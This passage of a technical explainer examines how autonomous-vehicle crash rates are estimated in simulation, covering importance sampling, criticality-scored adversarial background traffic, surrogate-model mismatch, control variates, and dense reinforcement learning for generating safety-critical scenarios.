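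The team chose different caps because real collisions are unevenly spread, with most at intersections and fewer than 10% at roundabouts. The team argues in the preprint that treating all locations equally would require longer runs before the overall crash rate settled. A multiplier also keeps weak threats rare. It raises a one-in-a-billion collision to three in a million, whereas the 2021 formula could make the maneuver behind it happen about half the time. But very rare collisions may still be too rare to observe.

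### Vehicles acting together

Because the program scores each background vehicle separately, it can miss dangers that two vehicles create together. Suppose car B brakes hard just as a third car pulls alongside the ego vehicle and blocks its way out. If the ego vehicle could easily handle either event alone, neither car gets a high score.

Even if the program selects one of the two vehicles, the other still has to make its move by chance. If each move has a natural probability of 0.001, both happen together in one of every million such seconds. Raising one probability to 0.5 increases that to one in 2,000, while raising both would increase it to one in four.

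The statistic about fatal injuries is weaker support for using a single critical vehicle than it appears. It counts the vehicles in the crash, not the drivers who contributed to it. If a driver swerves to avoid one car and hits another, the car that caused the swerve might not be counted. Many crashes in the 91.5% also involve only one vehicle, such as a car running off the road, so they provide no evidence about how background vehicles cause crashes.

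Feng and colleagues call the extension to several critical vehicles straightforward. The formula for q is easy to extend, but the scoring would take more computation. With eight nearby vehicles and 33 maneuvers each, the program calculates 264 scores per second. Scoring every pair of maneuvers by every pair of vehicles would require about 30,000. Altering more maneuvers would also bring back some of the noise that the method avoids.

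The 2021 rule does produce some crashes involving several vehicles, because the program chooses a new critical vehicle every second. In one of the paper's examples, the tested car changes lanes to avoid a vehicle that is cutting in, and collides with another that does the same. In another, two vehicles ahead on the left move toward the tested car one after the other, and it runs into the back of one that has cut in. So the rule handles simultaneous action poorly, when neither vehicle is dangerous until the other moves.

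Some more recent methods deliberately select groups of vehicles. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) records ordinary simulated traffic, then builds a graph to find the background vehicles with the most influence on the situation. It rewrites critical stretches of their paths so that together they box in the ego vehicle or block its view. In *LLM-attacker* (2025), several large language models jointly pick the attacking vehicles, and two attackers gave the best balance between causing crashes and saving computing time. Both methods find failures, but estimating a crash rate from those failures would also require the probability that real drivers would act together in the same way.

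### Dangers that build up over time

The 2021 program can track a danger for many seconds when one car is following another, but it looks only one second ahead at lane changes. Some crashes take longer to develop. For example, a truck comes alongside, then a slower car appears ahead, and then that car brakes. The early moves create no immediate danger, so they may get no score, and the vehicles reach these positions only when natural traffic happens to put them there. If that happens once every 10,000 miles, the program will simulate about 10,000 miles for each opportunity to make the last move more likely.

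The definition of A also has a gap, because it counts only a crash with the vehicle that makes the maneuver. In a simulated crash described in Sun, Yan and colleagues' paper on TeraSim, a vehicle cuts in ahead of a car running Autoware, which brakes hard to a stop. The other vehicle drives away, the Autoware car accelerates very slowly, and a second vehicle hits it from behind. Under the 2021 definition, this crash adds nothing to the score of the cut-in that started it. The program might well select the second vehicle once the ego vehicle has stopped, but the cut-in has to happen first for some other reason.

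TeraSim defines each dangerous behavior by a trigger condition, an action, and a probability. For example, a vehicle might become a candidate for causing a rear-end crash when another vehicle is within 20 meters ahead and at least 5 meters per second slower. TeraSim then uses a learned method to adjust how often such behaviors occur. A trigger is easy to understand and can start an action that lasts several seconds, but somebody has to think of it in advance, whereas the 2021 scores need no list of dangerous situations.

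Another approach is to keep the same attacker for longer. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a classifier that rates every surrounding vehicle at each control step on 13 features, including distance, closing speed, time to collision, and recent movement toward the target. A new vehicle takes over as the attacker only after ranking first for a set number of consecutive steps. This prevents rapid switching between two almost equally threatening vehicles and gives an attack time to develop. However, the features cover only the vehicles' positions and motion, not exposure frequency, so the ranking alone can't distinguish an attack that drivers often make by accident from one they almost never make.

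### When the surrogate drives differently

The most serious errors occur when the surrogate is a better driver than the system under test. Suppose the real system fails to detect vehicles that slowly change into its lane from 60 meters ahead, and always hits them. The surrogate would detect them and brake gently, so the maneuver's challenge is zero. If another maneuver makes the vehicle critical, the program multiplies the natural probability of the slow lane change by ε. With ε = 0.5, a maneuver that always causes a crash becomes half as common as it is in ordinary traffic.

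The opposite error, in which the surrogate crashes in situations that the real system handles easily, is less harmful. The program wastes interventions on maneuvers that don't make the real system crash, so the test takes longer.

The 2021 results show that the surrogate doesn't have to be very accurate. AV-II was a neural network that followed other cars more closely than AV-I did, and NADE still reduced the number of tests by a factor of thousands. But both cars knew the exact positions of the vehicles around them and chose from the same 33 maneuvers as the traffic. Real driving software can fail in ways that neither car could, such as by not detecting a vehicle.

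*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* also reports a separate set of scripted tests, in which Autoware crashed 102 times when another vehicle merged into a roundabout. In 96 of those crashes, its average braking was 0.5 m/s² or less. A surrogate that brakes like a person would rate many of those merges as much safer than they are for Autoware. The tests in traffic still found many crashes, but Autoware crashes so often that even poorly targeted tests would find some. With a much safer system, the few remaining failures could be ones that the surrogate does not share, and the tests could miss them.

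Feng and colleagues suggest building the surrogate from test results for an earlier version of the same software. This should be closer to the real system than a general traffic model, but it won't reflect faults introduced by an update, which developers most need help finding. The surrogate will rate a maneuver as harmless even if it exposes a new fault, because the earlier version didn't have that fault.

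## Why can the crash rate still be measured when the traffic is made more dangerous?

The tested car crashes far more often in the altered traffic than it would in ordinary traffic. The tester corrects for this with importance sampling, which gives a crash less weight the more the program raised its probability.

### Weighting the crashes

In the example from the previous section, car A cuts in with a probability of 0.001 in ordinary traffic and 0.5005 in the altered traffic, and one in five cut-ins leads to a crash. If the tester simulates that second 10,000 times in the altered traffic, car A will cut in about 5,005 times and cause about 1,001 crashes. Counting the crashes directly gives a crash probability of 10%.

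The tester instead multiplies each crash by a weight, which is the probability of the maneuver in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the altered traffic. For the cut-in, this is 0.001/0.5005, or about 0.002. The 1,001 crashes then count as two, so the crash rate is 2/10,000, or 0.0002. This equals the rate in ordinary traffic, 0.001 × 0.2.

If car A does not cut in, the weight is 0.999/0.4995, or 2. The run keeps this weight, which affects the estimate only if a crash happens later. The average weight over all runs is 0.5005 × 0.002 + 0.4995 × 2, which is 1.

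The weighted crash rate in the altered traffic matches the rate in ordinary traffic, but takes far fewer runs to measure. By the 30/p rule, measuring it to a relative half-width of 0.3 would take about 150,000 runs in ordinary traffic. It takes about 270 in the altered traffic, because a tenth of those runs end in a crash and all the crashes have the same weight.

A full test can contain several critical moments, and its weight is the product of the weights at each of them:

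P(A) ≈ (1/n) × Σ I(i) × ∏ R(k), with R(k) = P(u|s) / q(u|s)

Here n is the number of tests, I(i) is 1 if test i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise, and R(k) is the weight of the critical vehicle's maneuver at critical moment k. If car A holds back for three critical seconds and cuts in during the fourth, the weights multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 × 0.002 = 0.016.

Everything the tester left unchanged has the same probability in both kinds of traffic, so it contributes a factor of 1 to the product of ratios. This includes the starting arrangement, the other vehicles' maneuvers and the uncritical seconds. It also includes the driving system's own decisions, so the tester does not need to know how the system works. Liu, Wang and colleagues use the same product of ratios in their 2026 method.

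The correction requires known probabilities, which are available in a simulator but not on a public road. A company can deliberately send its cars to difficult intersections, but it would have to know how much more often they meet each danger there than in ordinary driving. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to reduce test effort, found no work that calculates how much road testing this approach could save.

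### What "unbiased" means

An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true value. A weighted estimate is unbiased only if q(x) is above zero for every stretch of traffic x that can occur naturally and end in a crash. Feng and colleagues meet this condition by letting the critical vehicle drive naturally with probability ε.

The surrogate model does not have to be accurate for this to hold. A bad surrogate makes the estimate noisier but does not change its long-run average.

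The "true value" is the crash rate in the modeled traffic, so errors in the traffic model carry over into the estimate. The guarantee also applies to the average of many experiments. A tester usually runs only one, and an unbiased estimate can still be far too low in nearly every experiment.

### Why altering everything fails

If altering one vehicle saves so many tests, it might seem better to alter all of them. Feng and colleagues explain why this fails with a known result about importance sampling, which they call Lemma 1:

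σ² ≥ P(A)² × (exp[D] − 1)

σ² is the variance of a single test's weighted result. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the altered traffic is from the ideal. In ideal traffic, every run would end in a crash, and each kind of crash would have its natural share. Every run would also have the same weight, equal to the crash probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this traffic without already knowing the answer.

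The probability of a run is a product over vehicles and time steps, so its logarithm is a sum, and D is the sum of the errors in all the altered maneuvers. If D grows in proportion to the number of maneuvers, the variance grows exponentially with that number.

For example, suppose each altered maneuver adds 0.01 to D. A relative half-width of 0.3 takes about 30 × σ²/P(A)² tests, which is at least 30 × (exp[D] − 1). Nearby vehicles make about 95 maneuvers in a 400-meter test, so D is 0.95 and the minimum is about 48 tests. The minimum rises to about 1,300 tests over a mile, with 381 maneuvers, and to about 10¹⁸ over ten miles.

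Crude Monte Carlo, which counts crashes in ordinary traffic, avoids this problem because it takes 30/p tests however many variables a crash depends on. Feng and colleagues therefore combine the two methods, using importance sampling for the few critical maneuvers and natural probabilities for the rest.

Their Theorem 1 gives the variance of the combination:

σ² = P(A)² × D_χ²(q*(x_c) ‖ q(x_c)) + D(x_c ‖ x)

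Here x_c stands for the critical maneuvers, q* for their ideal probabilities, and q for the probabilities actually used. D_χ² is another measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. The first term depends only on the critical maneuvers, however many other vehicles are on the road. The second term remains because the critical maneuvers do not fully determine whether there is a crash.

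This leftover can make up most of the variance. In the cut-in example, dividing both terms by P(A)² gives about 1 for the first term and 8 for the leftover. They add up to 9, and 30 × 9 gives the 270 runs found above. The leftover is large because only one cut-in in five leads to a crash. If the tester made car A cut in every time, the first term would fall to zero, but the leftover would still be 4 and the estimate would take 120 runs.

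Feng and colleagues say that the theorem "resolves the challenge of high dimensionality", but it puts no upper limit on the leftover. It also assumes that the critical maneuvers are independent of everything else in the traffic. In a real sequence, if car A cuts in, the cars behind it brake, and this affects which vehicle is critical next. The assumption matters only for the claim about efficiency. The estimate is unbiased without it, because the program calculates each weight from the situation that arose.

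### The 2021 results

The method greatly reduced the number of tests required in simulation. The table shows how many 400-meter tests Feng and colleagues needed in a single experiment to reach a relative half-width of 0.3 for AV-I and AV-II, the two simulated cars from the previous section.

| Tested car | Natural traffic | Altered traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-I | 43,900,000 | 87,400 | about 500 times |
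| AV-II | 141,000,000 | 23,200 | about 6,000 times |

Measuring AV-I's crash rate took about 22,000 miles in the more dangerous traffic, instead of 11 million in naturalistic traffic. For AV-II it took about 5,800 miles instead of 35 million. The estimates from the two kinds of traffic agreed within the margin of error, at about one crash every 513,000 miles for AV-I and one every 1.54 million for AV-II.

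Scoring the vehicles adds little computing time. With ε = 0.5, each test in altered traffic took 7% to 10% longer than one in natural traffic. On 500 processor cores, AV-II's tests took about 2.7 days in natural traffic and 11 seconds in altered traffic.

The comparison of ε values in the previous section gives different totals because it averages ten repetitions. AV-II's 23,200 tests in the single experiment were almost four times its average for ε = 0.5 and ten times its average for ε = 0.3. The reduction for AV-II therefore ranges from 6,000 to 60,000 times, depending on which total is used.

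Such a wide spread suggests that the weights were very uneven. AV-II crashed in 4.6% of its tests in altered traffic, which is about 290,000 times its natural rate. If all those crashes had carried the same weight, about 620 tests would have been enough. When a few crashes with large weights make up much of the estimate, the number of tests depends on when those crashes happen to occur. Feng and colleagues report how many tests the repetitions took, but not the crash rate each one produced, so it is hard to tell whether the shortest ones stopped too early.

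They also compared the rates of five types of crash for AV-II. Two are rear-end crashes, in which the tested car hits a background vehicle or is hit by one. The other three are sideswipes, in which the tested car, the background vehicle or both are changing lanes. After weighting, all five rates agreed with those in natural traffic. This is a stronger check than comparing only the total crash rate, where an excess of one type could hide a shortage of another. It is strictest for the common types, because a type that makes up a tenth of all crashes takes ten times as many natural tests to measure as precisely as the total.

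The weights can also help engineers choose which crashes to study. Feng and colleagues use a small weight as one sign that a test is a good adversarial example, meaning a rare case that exposes a weakness. Each of these crashes adds very little to the estimated crash rate, so an engineer who wanted to lower that rate would start with the types of crash that have the largest total weight.

### Weights on a long trip

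Feng and colleagues write that their environment can test a car continuously for miles. It can generate a drive that long, but measuring a crash rate from it is harder because the weights multiply.

At a critical moment, a maneuver with no predicted danger has a weight of 1/ε, which is 2 when ε = 0.5. AV-I encounters about 6.5 critical moments per mile, or about 65 in a ten-mile trip. If the critical vehicle makes a maneuver with no predicted danger at every one of them, the weights multiply to 2⁶⁵, or about 4 × 10¹⁹. Such a trip is extremely unlikely in the altered traffic, but it is what usually happens on a real road.

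In this example, every moment of a trip is exactly like car A's, with a crash probability of 0.0002. The table shows how many test trips it takes to estimate the crash probability per trip to a relative half-width of 0.3.

| Critical moments per trip | Altered traffic | Natural traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 150,000 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 13 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| 20 | 780,000 | 7,500 |

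After 13 critical moments, or about two miles, the altered traffic is less efficient than natural traffic. After 20, it takes a hundred times as many trips as natural traffic. The program causes most crashes near the start of the trip, where their weights are small. A crash at the twentieth moment is very rare and can have a weight of about 1,000.

The 2021 experiment largely avoided this by using 400-meter tests, which contain only one or two critical moments on average. But every test starts with a new arrangement of vehicles and lasts about 13 seconds at 30 meters per second, so a danger that takes longer to develop can appear only if the starting arrangement already contains its early stages.

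A larger ε would also slow the growth of the weight. With ε = 0.9, each harmless moment multiplies the weight by only 1.11, but the critical vehicle attacks far less often. The caps in the 2026 tests of Autoware, 0.1 at intersections and 0.01 elsewhere, should have a similar effect. If the remaining probability goes to natural behavior, each harmless moment multiplies the weight by at most about 1.11 at intersections and 1.01 elsewhere. Over 20 such moments, the weight grows by a factor of at most about 8 or 1.2, compared with about a million when ε = 0.5.

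### Failures that the tests miss

A weighted estimate can also be wrong with no sign of error. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a system that can fail in two ways when the tester knows of only one. In the proof, a quantity follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails if the quantity is too high or too low. The tester moves the center of the curve to the upper failure point and weights the results.

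Suppose the system fails above 4 or below −3. The probability of failure is about 0.00138, nearly all of it from values below −3. With the curve centered on 4, a value below −3 is seven standard deviations away and occurs about once in 10¹² runs. After 10,000 runs, the tester will almost certainly have seen only failures above 4. The estimate will be about 0.00003, which is 44 times too low, but its relative half-width will be about 0.035, so the tester would have every reason to think it was accurate to within a few percent.

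The estimate is still unbiased. About once in 10¹² runs, a low failure occurs with a weight of at least several hundred million, and these results raise the average to the right value.

Arief and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. In a two-dimensional problem with two main regions of failure, a standard method that used a single bell curve found only one. Its estimates were about 50% too low, but its apparent relative error was mostly below 5%. They also simulated a car following a human driver who changed speed at random every four seconds for a minute. Two standard methods gave stable crash probabilities, but a more flexible method gave higher ones, so the stable results were probably too low. Crude Monte Carlo produced no crashes, so there was no direct count to compare these estimates with.

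The share of natural behavior in the 2021 method gives some protection, but not much in a short experiment. The driving system in the earlier example fails to detect cars changing slowly into its lane, while the surrogate detects them easily. If this fault causes one crash per 10 million tests in natural traffic, and crashes that the surrogate predicts occur at the same rate, the true crash rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per test.

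The altered traffic produces many of the predicted crashes, and the tester may reach the target precision after 20,000 tests. With ε = 0.5, the chance that at least one of those tests includes a slow lane change that ends in a crash is 20,000 × 0.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in a thousand. So although the average over all experiments is correct, in 999 experiments out of 1,000 the tester reports about half the true rate. In the remaining one, a single crash with a weight of 2 adds 2/20,000 to the estimate, making it about 500 times too high.

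Running natural traffic for longer would eventually reveal the fault, but would lose the time the method saves. The relative half-width does not help reveal the fault, because the tester calculates it only from the crashes that occurred.

One alternative to estimating the crash rate is to calculate an upper limit on it. Arief and colleagues do this by assuming that if a scenario causes a failure, every more extreme version of it does too, so any scenario milder than one the system has passed must be safe. They count every other scenario as a possible failure, and train a neural network to draw a simple boundary around these scenarios. The limit may be too high, and sampling error can make it too low, but missing a type of failure can't.

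The assumption is reasonable when one car follows another, because harder braking ahead is usually more dangerous. It is less reasonable in traffic with several lanes, where a vehicle crossing the tested car's path may hit it at moderate speed but get out of the way at a higher speed. Arief and colleagues accept that the guarantee does not hold in such cases, and suggest looking for a transformation of the variables that would restore it.

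### Using several surrogates

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) show in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that a badly matched surrogate can keep the estimated crash rate from converging to the rate in natural traffic. In their simulations, the tested car passes two others, and the rear car may pull out in front of it to overtake the slower car ahead. The estimate failed to converge when they built the altered traffic around a surrogate more cautious than the tested car. They attribute this to dangerous scenarios that the surrogate left out.

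The remedy is to use three surrogates, representing normal, aggressive and conservative driving. A scenario that one handles easily may be dangerous for another, so the altered traffic covers more kinds of failure. With equal shares for each surrogate, the estimates agreed with those from natural traffic for all three driving systems tested.

Equal shares are inefficient, though, because some of the surrogates will be unlike the system under test. Yang and colleagues therefore adapt the shares to each system. They first run tests that start in situations that at least one surrogate predicts to be dangerous, and use reinforcement learning to estimate how likely each maneuver is to make the system crash. The program favors maneuvers that it has rarely tried or for which the surrogates' predictions seem most wrong. It then chooses the shares that bring the surrogates' combined prediction closest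 to these estimates.

When the tested system was identical to the normal surrogate, the program gave that surrogate a share of 95%. The adjustment took 35,000 to 49,000 tests per system. The next table gives the average number of further tests needed to reach a relative half-width of 0.3.

| Tested system | Natural traffic | Equal shares | Adapted shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard car-following model | 123 million | 4.46 million | 2.78 million |
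| Same model, other settings | 70.1 million | 1.94 million | 1.52 million |
| Neural network | 157 million | 5.74 million | 3.67 million |

Adapting the shares cut the number of tests by 22% to 38%. The total reduction was by a factor of 43 to 46, much smaller than the factors of 500 and 6,000 in the 2021 experiment. Some of the difference may come from the different driving task, but covering several kinds of driver also requires more tests.

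This method does not solve the problem of the undetected slow lane change. Its proof of convergence holds only if every situation that is dangerous for the tested system is also dangerous for at least one surrogate. The learning program skips situations that are not dangerous for any surrogate and leaves their predicted danger at zero. Using three surrogates instead of one would not reveal the perception fault if all three detect other vehicles perfectly.

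### Adjusting the results afterwards

Another way to get by with fewer tests is to leave the traffic as it is and reduce the noise in the results. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) does this with control variates, which are quantities that vary along with the result and have a known average.

In the cut-in example, car A should cut in about 500 times in 1,000 runs of the altered traffic. If it cuts in 520 times, there will probably be about 4% too many crashes, and the tester can adjust the estimate downward. This correction needs no further tests, because the tester chose the probability of a cut-in and so knows the expected number of cut-ins exactly.

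Yang and colleagues use several surrogates and build control variates from the probabilities that each surrogate would have given to the maneuvers in a test. They find the best size for each correction by linear regression on the test results. Doing this for every time step would be impossible because ten surrogates and a ten-second scenario at ten steps per second would produce 10¹⁰² control variates. They therefore keep only the critical moments, group the tests by how many of these each one contains, and fit a separate regression to each group.

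In simulations of a similar overtaking situation, one experiment took 121 million tests in natural traffic, 6.76 million in altered traffic, and 592,000 with the adjustment. Reshuffling the results 200 times gave averages of 120 million, 8.71 million and 1.29 million. The adjustment cut the number of tests by a further factor of about 7 on average, compared with 11 in the single experiment.

The factor was smallest when the tested car was identical to one of the surrogates, because a mismatched surrogate makes the weighted results noisier and so leaves more noise for the adjustment to remove. The factor averaged about 10 over twelve versions of the car with different settings.

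Fitting the corrections to the same tests they adjust introduces a small bias, which Yang and colleagues consider negligible in most cases. The regression also cannot correct for types of crash that never occurred in the tests. If no test included a crash caused by a slow lane change, for example, the adjusted estimate will be too low, and its margin of error will be even narrower than that of the unadjusted estimate.

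## How can background vehicles learn when to act dangerously?

The 2021 program gives the critical vehicle the same chance of attacking at every critical moment, no matter how dangerous the moment is or how much of the trip is left. On trips longer than a couple of miles, this can make the weights too uneven to be useful. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fixed chance with a neural network that learns how likely an attack should be at each moment.

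As in the older method, criticality scores determine the critical vehicle and its dangerous maneuver, and all the other vehicles drive naturally. The network takes in the positions and speeds of the tested car and its neighbors, and outputs the probability, between 0.001 and 0.999, that the critical vehicle makes the dangerous maneuver. That vehicle's other maneuvers share the remaining probability in their natural proportions.

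A lower probability of a cut-in keeps the weights smaller. In the earlier example, car A held back with a weight of 2 at each critical moment, so 20 such moments gave a weight of about a million. If the network sets the probability of a cut-in at 0.05, holding back has a weight of 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05, and 20 such moments give a weight of only 2.7. But car A then cuts in less often, so there are fewer crashes to learn from. The best probability depends on the situation, and the network has to learn it by trial and error.

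### Why ordinary reinforcement learning fails

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's parameters so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The direction of the adjustment, called the policy gradient, is an average over the steps in the training data.

The simulated vehicles act every tenth of a second, so a 400-meter test at 30 meters per second has about 130 steps. The reward comes only at the end, so if a vehicle causes a crash by cutting in at step 90, the algorithm has no information about which step mattered and adjusts the network for all 130. The irrelevant adjustments cancel out over many crashes, but in natural traffic the first car that Feng and colleagues simulated crashed only once in about 6 million tests.

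Many reinforcement learning programs also estimate the value of each state, meaning the reward to expect from there on, partly from the estimated value of the next state. These estimates start out random, and with hardly any crashes to correct them, the program mostly updates one random number from another.

### Deleting the uncritical steps

The 2023 method, dense deep reinforcement learning, trains the network only on steps where the background vehicles' actions make a difference. A state s is uncritical if

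q(s,a) = v(s) for every action a

where q(s,a) is the expected reward after action a, and v(s) is the expected reward before the choice of action. The program deletes uncritical steps from the training data and joins the remaining ones together as if each led directly to the next. If a test has no critical steps, the program drops it altogether.

The final reward then passes back through critical steps only. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and made the tested car brake, and 2.8 seconds later a vehicle behind it on the right changed lanes and caused the crash. The 28 steps in between were uncritical. Many algorithms reduce the reward at each step as they pass it back. At a loss of 5% per step, deleting those 28 steps raises the share of the reward that reaches the cut-in from less than a quarter to 95%.

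It may seem that deleting most of the data would distort the gradient, but on average the deleted steps contribute nothing to it. Each step's contribution is

q(s,a) × ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to action a, and ∇π(a|s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise that probability. The network picks action a with probability π(a|s), so a state's average contribution is the sum of q(s,a) × ∇π(a|s) over all the actions. In an uncritical state, q is the same for every action, and what remains is the sum of ∇π(a|s). That sum is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and raising one lowers the others by the same total. Any single uncritical step still pushes the network in some direction, but the push is pure noise.

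Feng and colleagues prove that deleting the non-critical steps leaves the expected gradient unchanged and never increases its variance. Under one further assumption, the variance falls at least in proportion to the share of steps that remain, so if 0.7% of the steps are critical, it falls to at most 0.7% of its former value. As in Liu and Feng's proof about rarity, the assumption is that the size of a step's contribution doesn't depend on whether the step is critical. This is roughly true only at the start of training, which is where ordinary training gets stuck. Later, critical steps should make larger contributions, so deleting the others will remove less of the variance.

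The team showed this by training networks to cause as many crashes as possible on a three-lane highway. Each network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the tested car. Each vehicle had 33 possible maneuvers, so there were about 1.4 trillion combinations at every step. The reward was 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. One version of the network trained on all the data. The dense version trained only on critical steps, which meant deleting 80.5% of the tests and 99.3% of the steps, but was otherwise the same. The first version made no progress, while the dense version learned to cause more crashes.

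Some of these crashes involved several vehicles acting together. In one, a vehicle cut in from the front right while two others closed in from behind on either side, boxing in the tested car. The 2021 program rarely produces such crashes because it alters one vehicle at a time. The 2023 network that measures crash rates has the same limit, since it controls only the critical vehicle.

### The reward for measuring a crash rate

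Causing as many crashes as possible is the wrong goal for measuring a crash rate, because a network could do it by repeating one easy kind of crash. What the tester needs is a weighted estimate with as little variance as possible. The reward for a test x is therefore

r(x) = −I(x) × W_π(x) × W_b(x)

where I(x) is 1 if the test ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. W_π is the test's weight under the network's probabilities, P/q_π, and W_b is its weight under the probabilities that produced the training data, P/q_b. Every crash counts against the network, but a crash with small weights costs it very little.

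This reward comes from the formula for the variance. The weighted result of one test is I × W_π, and its variance is the average of (I × W_π)² minus the square of the crash rate. The crash rate is fixed by the car and the natural traffic, so only the average square can change. That average is over traffic generated with the network's probabilities, but the training data come from traffic generated with different ones, so each squared result must be multiplied by q_π/q_b. This turns W_π² into W_π × W_b. The average reward therefore equals minus the average square, so maximizing the reward minimizes the variance.

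Suppose car A cuts in with a probability of 0.01 in the training data, compared with 0.001 in natural traffic, so that W_b is 0.1. If the network's probability is also 0.01, W_π is 0.1 and a crash scores −0.01. If the network raises its probability to 0.5, W_π falls to 0.002 and the same crash scores −0.0002. The higher score corresponds to fewer test runs. Measuring the crash rate to a relative half-width of 0.3 takes about 15,000 runs with a probability of 0.01 and about 270 with 0.5.

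The same reward also discourages attacking too often on a long trip. If the network output 0.5 at every critical moment, a crash after 19 harmless moments would have a W_π of about 1,000 and a correspondingly large penalty. The program rescales the reward and limits it to between −100 and 100, so crashes with the largest W_π may be penalized less than the formula implies.

### Why the training data come from a fixed policy

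Feng and colleagues tried the obvious way to collect training data, which is to let the network control the traffic while it learns. Tests in the resulting traffic underestimated the car's crash rate, even though the rising number of crashes during training had looked like success.

The reward is never positive, so a network that controls its own training traffic can improve its score by avoiding crashes that have large weights. If it makes one kind of crash very unlikely, that kind disappears from the data, and no further training raises its probability again. The network can still produce more crashes of other kinds, which would explain why the total rose. The final test then misses a type of failure, much as the single bell curve did in the previous section.

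The team solved this by collecting all the training data with a separate, fixed policy. At each critical moment, this policy gives the dangerous maneuver a probability of 0.01 and divides the other 0.99 among the remaining maneuvers in their natural proportions. The network's output affects only the weight W_π, so the network can't remove crashes from the data. If it gives some kind of crash a low probability, those crashes still happen at the same rate, and each one now carries a large penalty.

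According to a second theorem, the ideal policy for collecting data produces each test with a probability proportional to q*²/q_π, where q* is the test's probability in the ideal altered traffic and q_π is its probability under the current network. If the network gives one kind of crash half its ideal probability, for example, the training data should contain twice the ideal share of that kind. Data collection should therefore concentrate on the tests that the network currently produces too rarely, but a network that collects its own data gets too few of them.

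Nobody knows q* in advance, so the fixed policy is a compromise. Feng and colleagues report that its exact setting matters little, and that 0.05 or 0.1 would work as well as 0.01.

### Results in simulation

The learned traffic cut the number of tests by a factor of about 1,000 to 2,000 on simulated highways. The table shows how many tests the first simulated car needed to reach a relative half-width of 0.3. The last column gives the share of tests with no critical steps.

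| Trip | Lanes | Natural traffic | Learned traffic | Reduction | No critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 2 | 190,000,000 | 91,000 | 2,100 times | 95.70% |
| 400 m | 3 | 100,000,000 | 44,000 | 2,300 times | 91.73% |
| 2 km | 2 | 48,000,000 | 24,000 | 2,000 times | 77.54% |
| 2 km | 3 | 25,000,000 | 17,000 | 1,500 times | 79.85% |
| 4 km | 2 | 29,000,000 | 13,000 | 2,200 times | 61.42% |
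| 4 km | 3 | 9,400,000 | 4,500 | 2,100 times | 58.92% |
| 25 km | 3 | 1,700,000 | 1,800 | 940 times | 8.83% |

On short tests, the learned traffic is not clearly better than the hand-written formula of 2021, which reduced testing by a factor of 500 for one simulated car and 6,000 for another. The roads and cars differed, so the comparison is rough. The result for 25-kilometer trips is more important, because that is about the length of an average American commute, which is why Feng and colleagues chose it. On three lanes, natural traffic takes around 40 million kilometers of driving whether the trips are 400 meters or 25 kilometers long. The learned traffic is less efficient on the long trips but still needs far less driving than natural traffic: about 18,000 kilometers with the short trips and 45,000 with the long ones.

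A 25-kilometer trip is much longer than the two miles at which a fixed attack probability of one half stopped being useful in the previous section's example. The learned probabilities are probably one reason why the method stayed useful over this distance. Another is that critical moments were much rarer than in 2021, when a 400-meter test contained one or two on average. In the 2023 tests, more than nine in ten trips of that length contained none. At 30 meters per second, a 25-kilometer trip has about 8,300 steps, and only about 20 of them were critical.

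To check accuracy, the team ran 234 million two-lane tests of 400 meters in natural traffic and 3.15 million in learned traffic. The tested car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the learned traffic, but after weighting, the rates of sideswipe, rear-end, angle and head-on crashes agreed with those in natural traffic, as did the distribution of speed differences at impact. However, the natural tests contained only about 37 crashes, too few to reveal a moderate error in any one type. Near misses allow a stricter comparison because there are many more of them, and they also agreed in time to collision, distance between vehicles, and the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it.

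The method also worked away from highways. In a simulation of a busy four-armed roundabout in Germany, it took 3,760 tests instead of 8.91 million, about 2,400 times fewer. The team later used learned traffic to test a real car on two test tracks.

These figures exclude training, which ran on 500 processor cores and collected 60,000 steps of data in each round. The simulator also has to run the uncritical steps, which the network never trains on. If all 60,000 collected steps were critical, and critical steps make up 0.22% of all simulated steps, each round would require about 27 million simulated steps, or roughly 760 hours of driving.

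### What the learned traffic depends on

The effort of training background traffic matters less if a developer can reuse it to test several driving systems. Feng and colleagues tested a second simulated car in the traffic they had trained on the first, without adjusting the traffic. The estimated crash rate was again accurate, and the test was about 1,000 times faster than a test in natural traffic.

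One successful transfer does not show that every pair of cars is similar enough for traffic designed around one to test the other. The second car must get into trouble in situations that the traffic already makes more common. Yang and colleagues found with an overly cautious surrogate that traffic designed around the wrong driver can leave out dangerous situations, so the estimate may never reach the true crash rate.

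The method also depends heavily on the criticality scores. These determine which steps the network trains on, which vehicle attacks, and which maneuver it uses. If the scores mark too many steps as critical, training is noisier but still sound. If they miss critical steps, the program deletes information it needed, and the proof that the expected gradient stays the same no longer applies.

Such misses are likely because the scores used in training estimate the danger only over a short period, such as one second. A state is defined as critical if an action there affects the chance of a crash at any later point in the test. When a truck pulls alongside the tested car ten seconds before a crash and blocks its escape, that step is critical but may have a score of zero. The network can learn to connect two critical moments several seconds apart, as it did in the crash with the 28 deleted steps,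 but it can't learn from an early move that was scored zero.

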